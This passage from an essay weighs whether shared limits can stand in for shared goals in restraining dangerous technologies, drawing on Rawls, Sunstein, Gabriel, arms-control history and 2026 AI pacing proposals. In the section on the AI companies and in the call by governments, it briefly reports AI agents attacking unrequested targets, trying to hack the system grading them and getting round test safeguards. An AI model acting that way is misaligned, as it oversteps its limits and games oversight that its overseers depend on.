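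The history is more complicated than the anecdote suggests. Maritain's formal part in the drafting was brief, according to *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018). He did introduce a 1949 volume of replies to a UNESCO survey on human rights, which some scholars later treated as proof that every culture accepts such rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale searched the archives and reports, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, that the volume printed 30 replies and that the archives held 22 more, along with a number of refusals. Many people at the time thought the rights of man were an eighteenth-century relic or a means of supporting capitalism. Goodale finds it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal.

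The United Nations nevertheless adopted the Declaration in December 1948, with no votes against and eight abstentions. Governments had agreed on a text without agreeing on a morality, roughly as Maritain had said they could. Agreement was easier because the text did not legally bind them.

Some people thought it was a mistake to leave out the reasons. The UNESCO Courier (2018) records that the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce answered the survey by calling for a public debate on the principles behind human dignity. Maritain himself warned, in a passage the Acton Institute quotes, that people will eventually give up values "about which they no longer have any intellectual conviction". This is consistent with his speech if each person has a firm reason, even if the reasons differ. But on technology he was closer to Joy than to Hobbes. He told UNESCO that "Fear is not enough to make men wise",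 and that people must direct the uses of science towards the true ends of human life.

The philosopher John Rawls asked what would make such an agreement last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he assumed that free people who reason well will keep disagreeing about religion and morality. He looked for principles of justice that people of each outlook could support for their own reasons, and he contrasted this kind of agreement with a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so any toleration between them was likely to end once one side became strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each side thinks toleration is right and keeps to it even when it is the stronger one.

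The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought even this demanded too much agreement on principle. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that judges with incompatible theories of law often agree on how to decide a case. He suggested that people stuck on an abstract question should move to a more concrete one and leave the theory unspoken. For instance, they may all want to protect an endangered species, though some think they owe it to nature and others hope for new medicines. He also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle, such as a constitution's promise of equality, but disagree about what it requires.

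On Maritain's view, a Catholic and a Marxist can both sign a ban on experiments that make bird flu easier for people to catch, while each still thinks the other's reasons are wrong. Rawls would ask whether either of their governments would keep to the ban after developing a vaccine that its rivals lacked. Sunstein might have them set aside the general ban and decide only whether a particular laboratory should do a particular experiment. Their agreement need not be spurious unanimity, because they can make the same forecast about the virus.

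Rawls's test is the hardest to pass. It is probably also the most important here, because a state that drops a ban as soon as it gets ahead may do irreparable harm before anyone can respond. Governments that hold back only because they fear one another are much closer to a truce than to a lasting agreement.

### Gabriel on principles for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has applied Rawls's idea to the principles that people build into AI. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that discovering the true moral theory would not settle which principles to use, because its discoverers could not convince everybody by evidence and reason alone and would have to impose it. He looks instead for principles that a worldwide overlapping consensus could support.

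One candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But Gabriel finds that rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, such as which goals an AI should put first, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have much less support. This trade-off is a serious problem for someone designing an AI, which needs guidance in every situation, but a smaller one for someone who only wants to rule out a few technologies.

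Following Rawls, Gabriel also asks what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out acts that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to want opportunities for human control.

His later work puts more weight on how people choose the principles. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which he wrote with Vafa Ghazavi, argues that people must choose them collectively to avoid some people imposing their views on others. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose that AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces. Leibo and colleagues would instead let communities shape their own systems. All three proposals rely on agreement about procedure at least as much as agreement about limits.

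### People who want more than survival

A limit that protects survival need not take sides against More, even though he ranks other goals above it. In his essay, he calls human extinction an "utterly rotten result". He grants that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it greatly reduced the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he thinks it would meet neither condition.

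More can accept a limit without putting survival first. He only has to value survival enough to give up what that particular limit rules out, and survival is useful for almost anything else he wants, as Hayek's argument about shared means suggests. He would give up very little under a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild if a safer design did the same work.

People who disagree about what counts as survival are harder to satisfy. *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a reply to Joy on a transhumanist mailing list, describes intelligent machines as our "Mind Children" and says that their succeeding us would be no more tragic than our biological children doing so. Someone who holds this view could sign a pledge against extinction and then, in good conscience, build the robots that Joy feared.

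There are also people who do not want peace. Hobbes mentions poor and hardy men who are unhappy with their lot, and anyone who longs for military command. He wanted a sovereign to restrain such people, and Hart wanted the willing majority to coerce them. Societies handle murder this way, and they survive the murders they fail to prevent. But if one person can release a plague from a garage, the agreement of everyone else may justify stopping him and still leave them unable to do it.

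### One in a thousand or one in a million

A more serious difficulty is that a limit can hide a trade-off between benefits and safety, as the word "safe" did in the polls. Suppose Ines and Walter both sign a pledge to allow "no serious risk of extinction". Ines would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, but Walter only one in a million.

| | Ines | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable chance of extinction per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
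| Resulting chance over a century | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Resulting chance over a thousand years | 63% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths per year among 8 billion people | 8 million | 8,000 |

They need not disagree about any fact. Suppose both expect a technology to save 8 million lives a year, somewhat fewer than cancer takes. Ines counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would kill 8 billion of them, so the technology breaks even for her at a yearly chance of

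8 million / 8 billion = 1 in 1,000

Walter also counts the people who would never be born, and he gives them 999 times as much weight in total as the living. For him, extinction is as bad as losing 8 trillion lives, so the technology breaks even at

8 million / 8 trillion = 1 in 1,000,000

Their limits differ only because they disagree about how much future generations matter. That is a dispute about ends, which the pledge was supposed to avoid. Their limits also depend on the technology's benefits. If it saved only 8,000 lives a year, Ines too would tolerate a risk of no more than one in a million.

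One argument for agreeing only on limits is that it leaves Ines and Walter just a narrow range to argue about. Both would forbid this technology if its yearly risk were above 1 in 1,000, and both would allow it if the risk were below 1 in 1,000,000. For risks in between, they could compromise on a threshold, such as the geometric mean of about 1 in 32,000, or let somebody else decide.

Regulators set numerical limits on risk without first agreeing on the purpose of life. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the highest yearly risk of death it would normally tolerate at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. But regulators usually have accident records to work from, and there are none for human extinction caused by technology.

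If we spread the worried forecasters' 20 per cent chance of catastrophe evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 350 a year. That is too high for both Ines and Walter, so the gap between their limits makes no practical difference. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent comes to about 1 in 64,000 a year, which Ines would accept and Walter would not. Walter can therefore oppose the technology without knowing which forecasters are right, but Ines has to find out. A strict limit can make agreement about the facts less important, but only for people willing to accept a limit that strict.

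The trade-off disappears when the forbidden thing has no worthwhile use, because then even Ines would accept no risk. It is mild when people can get the same benefits in a safer way. It is worst in fields such as pathogen research, where the experiments that might produce a cure can also produce the danger.

### Who draws the line

Ines and Walter agreed only until somebody asked for a number, and published principles for AI have a similar weakness. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found that 84 sets of guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They also found wide differences in how people interpreted these principles and wanted to apply them. For example, some people think fairness concerns only how a system treats individuals, while others think it also covers who gains and loses from the technology. Companies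 had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature".

One reply, suggested by Sunstein's work, is that vague wording lets people start cooperating and settle its meaning later, case by case, as courts do with a constitution's promise of equality. But this takes time and relies on later courts to correct bad rulings, which works only if people survive the mistakes.

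The parties could instead ban specific acts and leave the level of risk out of the rule. The rule against free-living replicators does this, since an engineer can apply it without any view about future generations. Such a rule will sometimes forbid a harmless machine and will miss dangers its drafters did not foresee, so somebody will have to keep revising it.

Whichever wording they choose, the parties need someone whose decisions they will accept even when they lose. Hobbes likewise argued that nobody can make a law until people "have agreed upon the person that shall make it". Agreement on limits can replace agreement on ends, but the parties also need some agreement on procedure, unless the limit is so plain that everyone can see when somebody crosses it.

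## What agreements on dangerous technology have required

Governments and scientists have already given up some technologies, or tried to. Their record is evidence on whether people must share goals before they will hold back, as Postrel's objection requires, and whether sharing goals is enough to make them hold back, which is closer to what Joy hoped.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Joy calls this a "shining example of relinquishment" and points out that the country acted alone and set no conditions. He says Americans realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily.

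Only one government had to agree, and the people who shaped its decision had different reasons and didn't have to settle where humanity was headed. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap substitute for them. Many defence officials doubted that they could rely on a weapon that takes days to work and drifts with the wind. Nixon also wanted to answer critics of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

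The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the limit to countries on both sides of the Cold War, and nearly 190 states now belong to it. They may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. But the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

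The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. The belief was convenient for people in his job, but inspections could have tested it twenty years earlier.

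The biological weapons inspections that Joy took as his model did not yet exist in 2000, when negotiators were still drafting the rules. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose company secrets. Joy himself had written that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. This was the underlying difficulty with biological weapons, since the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax.

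### The ozone layer

The most successful agreement of this kind concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they later decided to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances that the protocol controls.

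The large producers and users of CFCs mattered most at first. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. American officials wanted to prevent skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost about $21 billion, even if no other country acted. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes. China and India wanted cheap refrigerators and stayed out until richer countries set up a fund in 1990 to help pay for the change. Postrel had named those two countries among those that would refuse to give up nanotechnology, but with CFCs they held out for payment and then joined, much as the hopeful bloc did in the earlier bargain.

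Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they agreed on the facts. Researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the measurements that firmly linked it to CFCs came just after the signing. The protocol made staying out costly by requiring members to stop trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

The Montreal Protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell. But CFCs are easier to detect than a pathogen in a freezer, because anyone with the right instruments can measure them in the open air. CFCs also had substitutes, and countries couldn't use them to threaten their neighbours. The protocol is strong evidence that restraint doesn't need shared goals, but weaker evidence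 that governments could repeat the success with a weapon.

### Human cloning

By contrast, the attempt to ban human cloning failed. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. No government defended the practice.

Governments disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create an embryo by the same technique used in reproductive cloning, then destroy it to obtain stem cells. The United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican wanted to ban both kinds of cloning. Britain, Belgium and others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. Opponents of all cloning feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would imply that research on embryos was acceptable, so many of them preferred no treaty to a partial one.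 Supporters of the research preferred no treaty to a total ban. Having no treaty was therefore the second choice of both camps, and neither had much reason to compromise.

In November 2003 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put off the question of a treaty on human cloning. Governments gave up on the treaty the following year. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it and continued to allow cloning research.

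Governments agreed on the limit and still could not write it into law, which is a problem for the view that agreement on limits is enough. Their deeper dispute was about the moral status of an embryo, the kind of question Maritain hoped people could leave aside. They could not do so because the ban had to either mention research or omit it, and both sides thought that even omitting it would imply a position.

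Nobody has produced a credible report of a cloned baby, even though the cloning treaty failed. Dozens of countries passed their own bans, animal experiments suggested that many cloned children would die or be born with serious defects, and few scientists wanted to try. This suggests that a global treaty matters less when hardly anyone stands to gain by breaking it.

### Mirror life

For some technologies, only a few people have to agree. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each kind. Scientists have made some mirror-image proteins and may eventually be able to build a whole bacterium from reversed molecules. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might not detect it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either.

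In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support the work. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her research towards one.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied until the next year, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules.

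The scientists who warned about mirror life needed only the laboratories capable of creating it and their funders, not all of humanity, to accept a limit against doing so. This was easier because most of those scientists agreed on what was likely to happen, as well as fearing it. They also did not have to give up much, because they wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue. The human body breaks down such molecules slowly, so some might make good drugs.

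The restraint has not faced a hard test, because the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and nobody has yet had to turn down the chance to make one. Researchers also disagree about how early to stop, particularly about whether to build a mirror ribosome, which would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. As the techniques get cheaper, more people will have to agree, and Joy worried about what happens when one of them has a grudge.

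### Why wanting the same thing is not enough

Two blocs that both want to be safe from a dangerous technology and from each other can still come into conflict, much as Francis I of France and his rival Charles V did because both wanted Milan. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is what Bloc A gets and the second is what Bloc B gets, with higher numbers being better.

Suppose each bloc would most like to have the technology while the other does not. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

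| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Each bloc would gain by breaking its promise, so talking will not help, but a penalty for racing would. If a bloc lost 2 points whenever it raced, A would do better to hold back in both cases. It would get 3 instead of 2 when B held back, and 0 instead of −1 when B raced. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in roughly this way.

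If the technology is so dangerous that even the bloc that got it first would rather nobody had it, the 3s and 4s change places and everything else stays the same.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, although any of them can leave to chase a hare. A should hold back if it is sure that B will, and race if it expects B to race. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so holding back is better only when *p* is more than one half. Two blocs that both prefer restraint can therefore still race if each doubts that the other will hold back.

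Alibek's story fits the stag hunt if he was right about what his colleagues believed. But if Soviet leaders wanted a weapon their rivals lacked, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and showing them empty American laboratories would have made no difference.

Joy could reply that he had a deeper kind of agreement in mind. Near the end of his essay, he praises a utopia that the French writer Jacques Attali calls Fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others. If each bloc cared as much about the other's result as about its own, it would add up the two numbers in each cell. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sums are 6 if both hold back, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Each bloc would then hold back regardless of what the other did, so there would be no race.

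Shared goals can bring restraint if they include this much concern for the other side. Such concern goes far beyond agreeing that plagues are bad, and it still might not be enough. More feared that restraint by one bloc alone would leave the whole world worse off than a race. If so, two perfectly generous blocs would still each have to guess whether the other would show restraint.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

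The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested part of this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student some money and 20 chips, which they could keep or contribute to the group. Ten of a student's chips were worth €0.10 each if kept and the other ten €1 each, while every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group contributed too few chips, a simulated catastrophe cost every member a large sum. Students could discuss targets and make pledges first, but nobody could enforce the pledges.

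In one version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and that missing it would cost each of them €15. If everyone has promised 15 chips and the others keep their promises, a student who holds back one of the expensive chips saves €1 but causes the catastrophe and loses €15. Each student therefore does best by cooperating if the others do, which makes the game a stag hunt. Groups usually avoided the catastrophe. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss.

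In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. With the usual payment of €0.05, the contributor got back €0.20 for a chip worth €1, although the ten students together gained €2. The students therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation collapsed. Groups still proposed ambitious targets, but members pledged less than their share and then contributed less than they had pledged.

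The students had the same goal and faced the same loss in both versions, and only their knowledge of the threshold differed. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered when they narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough. A game played for a few euros is a poor model of how superpowers behave, and the students could not punish one another as states can. But the game isolates one cause of failure that would be hard to separate from the others in a study of real treaties.

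This matters for transformative technologies because nobody knows exactly where their thresholds are. Ines and Walter disagreed about how much risk to tolerate. Even if they agreed on a limit, they would not know which experiment would exceed it, and researchers at each laboratory could assume that one more experiment was probably safe.

### Whether disagreement causes arms races

Joy was right that an arms race could start if humanity did not agree on what it wanted. But in both tables, the blocs could race even if they agreed on what is worth having, because each would gain by getting ahead or fears what the other will do.

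Rivals have also stopped arms races without settling their differences. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about what makes a good society, but they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. They let each other's inspectors watch, and by 1991 they had eliminated almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union and ended in 2019, after Washington accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

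Britain and France lend Joy's view some support, since both have nuclear weapons and neither arms itself against the other. Countries with similar values and a long alliance fear each other less, which in the stag hunt means a higher *p*. Shared goals probably make restraint easier in this way, but they are one of several sources of confidence, and countries can arrange inspections faster than they can come to share goals.

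### The AI companies' promises

In September 2026 the leaders of two rival AI companies said they might have to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them.

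Amodei proposed three steps, and each needs a wider circle of people to agree:

- Companies give outside evaluators permanent access, like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law may stand in the way.
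- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not promise to slow down alone. Amodei argued that coordination would let companies take more time over safety without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead, which is the reasoning of someone who expects to lose by holding back first.

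*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI and Anthropic then each took a limited step independently. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security reviews, and that Anthropic said in November it would delay training its next generation by at least six weeks. Such steps are better evidence of a company's intentions than a speech because they require a sacrifice. But a company can also tolerate a pause of a few weeks while it waits to see what its rivals do.

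### Governments without the two that matter most

Governments made their own appeal the same month. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September with 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The call warns of serious risks to safety and security, and mentions AI systems that had already got round the safeguards in their tests. The governments wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and perhaps an international body to oversee them.

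Neither the United States nor China signed, and companies in those two countries build most of the models in question. The Montreal Protocol guarded against this problem by requiring ratification from countries that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals before it could take effect. A treaty on advanced AI with a similar rule based on computing power could hardly take effect without both countries.

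In November, governments and companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which almost anyone could sign. It would be harder to get the same signatures on a rule for cases in which wide availability makes a model less secure.

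### Where to draw a line for AI

Much of the argument has since moved from whether to have a limit to how to measure one. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control was both a reason to keep building AI and a reason to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They proposed limits that could loosen over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. They argued that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind.

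Their preferred measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among four words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures help competitors, but saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this.

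Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures in return and offering to work on shared measures. He accepts the aim and writes that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well.

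According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, he compares two older OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had lower perplexity than o3, meaning it predicted text better, but it scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. He adds that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse while barely reducing what the model can do. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

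Outside analysts mostly agree that limiting pre-training perplexity would be useful, but that developers could get around the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but think other proposals would do more. To illustrate how a developer could game it, they note that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as it did among the best models overall. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

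The two companies state nearly the same goal and have begun to share data that companies normally keep secret, but they still have no limit. As Faisal points out, OpenAI's post gives no number for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but the missing number is important. Barrett and Dannenberg's students failed when they did not know where the danger started, and nobody knows what level of perplexity, or any other measure, makes an AI system impossible to control.

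People can set a threshold for a penalty even when they are guessing about where the danger begins. If companies were certain to lose access to computer chips once they passed an agreed score, that score would work like the known threshold of 150 chips in the experiment. The score would have to be hard to game and easy for outsiders to check, which is why the technical dispute over perplexity matters.

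### Why rivals might sign

Amodei's last step is the hardest, because neither Washington nor Beijing will slow down while it thinks the other is speeding up. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two could agree anyway. She writes that they will not settle their differences over privacy, censorship or military use, but they "need agreement on catastrophe". Neither gains if AI systems copy themselves out of anyone's control or help somebody make a plague. She proposes that they choose warning signs in advance, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow down when the signs appear. Since perfect verification is impossible, the aim would be to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so serious, that complying is the better choice.

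A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had already drafted a similar treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the computation used to train any AI system and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI.

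The draft is written for parties that do not trust each other. A rival could sign because it, too, would lose everything if somebody built a superintelligence that nobody could control. It also would not have to take the other side's word, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could locate and count. This makes AI harder to monitor than CFCs, which anyone can detect in the air, but easier than germs, which can be hidden in a freezer.

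In terms of the two tables, the argument works only if governments believe they are in a stag hunt. A leader who thinks his country could win the race and control the result is in a prisoner's dilemma, and would sign only if the penalties were large enough. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They also warn that better training methods could weaken the treaty, because developers would get more ability out of the same number of chips and inspectors who count chips would miss the change.

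## Whether lack of agreement is a reason to wait

Postrel concluded from humanity's disagreement that people should press on with new technology. Others conclude from the same disagreement that nobody may go ahead until it ends. Both conclusions need a further premise about what should happen in the meantime. Postrel assumes that a technology is allowed until somebody shows good reason to stop it, while her opponents assume that a technology that endangers everybody is forbidden until nearly everybody has accepted it.

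### Gene-edited babies

The best-known official version of the second view concerns germline editing, which changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), said that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The organisers pointed out that altered genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay within one country.

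Their second condition requires much less agreement than Joy asked for, because people would have to agree only about one use of one technique, not about where humanity is headed. Laboratory research could continue in the meantime, as could treatments that change only the patient's own body.

The consensus condition did not last long. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that regulators should permit clinical trials for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had helped write the 2015 statement, objected in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) that the committee had stopped asking whether to edit the germline and was asking only which edits to allow.

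In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of a second summit, then meeting in Hong Kong, called his work irresponsible. But they no longer mentioned consensus in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They expected public acceptance to vary between jurisdictions and wanted to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. The following year, in a passage that UNAM Global reprints, 18 signatories of a call for a moratorium revived the condition, but asked only for a consensus within each nation that wanted to proceed.

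The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) still called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and set safety, legal approval and rigorous oversight as minimum conditions. ISCT (2025), a society for cell and gene therapy, joined two other bodies in calling for a ten-year global moratorium, partly because there was no global ethical consensus. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that by September 2026 a New York startup, Origin Genomics, was trying to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, it will have gone a long way towards meeting the 2015 condition on safety, but the condition requiring broad societal consensus will still be unmet.

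### Superintelligence and solar geoengineering

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) also sets two conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and once there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters, so the signatories did not have to share a vision of the future.

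Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, told the Future of Life Institute that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second would keep superintelligence forbidden if the public did not want it, even if every scientist thought it safe.

Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts the argument over the statement's wording. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under that condition. Max Tegmark answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of announcing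 an aim before working out the details, but those details include how to tell whether the conditions have been met. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire onwards, had ever met such conditions. Probably very few have, but hardly any of them could have killed everyone.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles released in the stratosphere. In January 2022 more than 60 scholars launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement initiative to prevent its use. In *Solar geoengineering*, Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022) begin much as Postrel did, by doubting that countries will agree on how much to cool the planet, for how long, or at which latitudes to release the particles. Every country would feel the effects, and the poorest would be least able to cope with a mistake. They argue that fair control would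 therefore require a collective veto for the most vulnerable countries, which they do not expect powerful countries to grant. They conclude that nobody should use the technology.

Governments that joined the agreement would refuse to fund the development of solar geoengineering, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy the technology or promote it in international bodies. The agreement would bind only its members, and a coalition could start it without waiting for other governments. So its supporters want much wider consent for cooling the planet than for refusing to cool it, and they need to justify the difference.

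### Consent and the default

Their main reason is that nobody should impose a grave risk on people who have not accepted it. A surgeon may operate on a patient who accepts a 1 per cent chance of dying, but she may not impose the same chance on a passer-by, even to save several other people. A laboratory that works on a dangerous pathogen imposes a risk on billions of people who, like the passer-by, have not accepted it. They cannot move out of range, and they cannot be compensated if they die.

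*Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), by campaigners for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, argues that "Consultation that informs but does not bind is not consent". It also calls for reversing the burden of proof by requiring developers to show that solar geoengineering is safe and governable.

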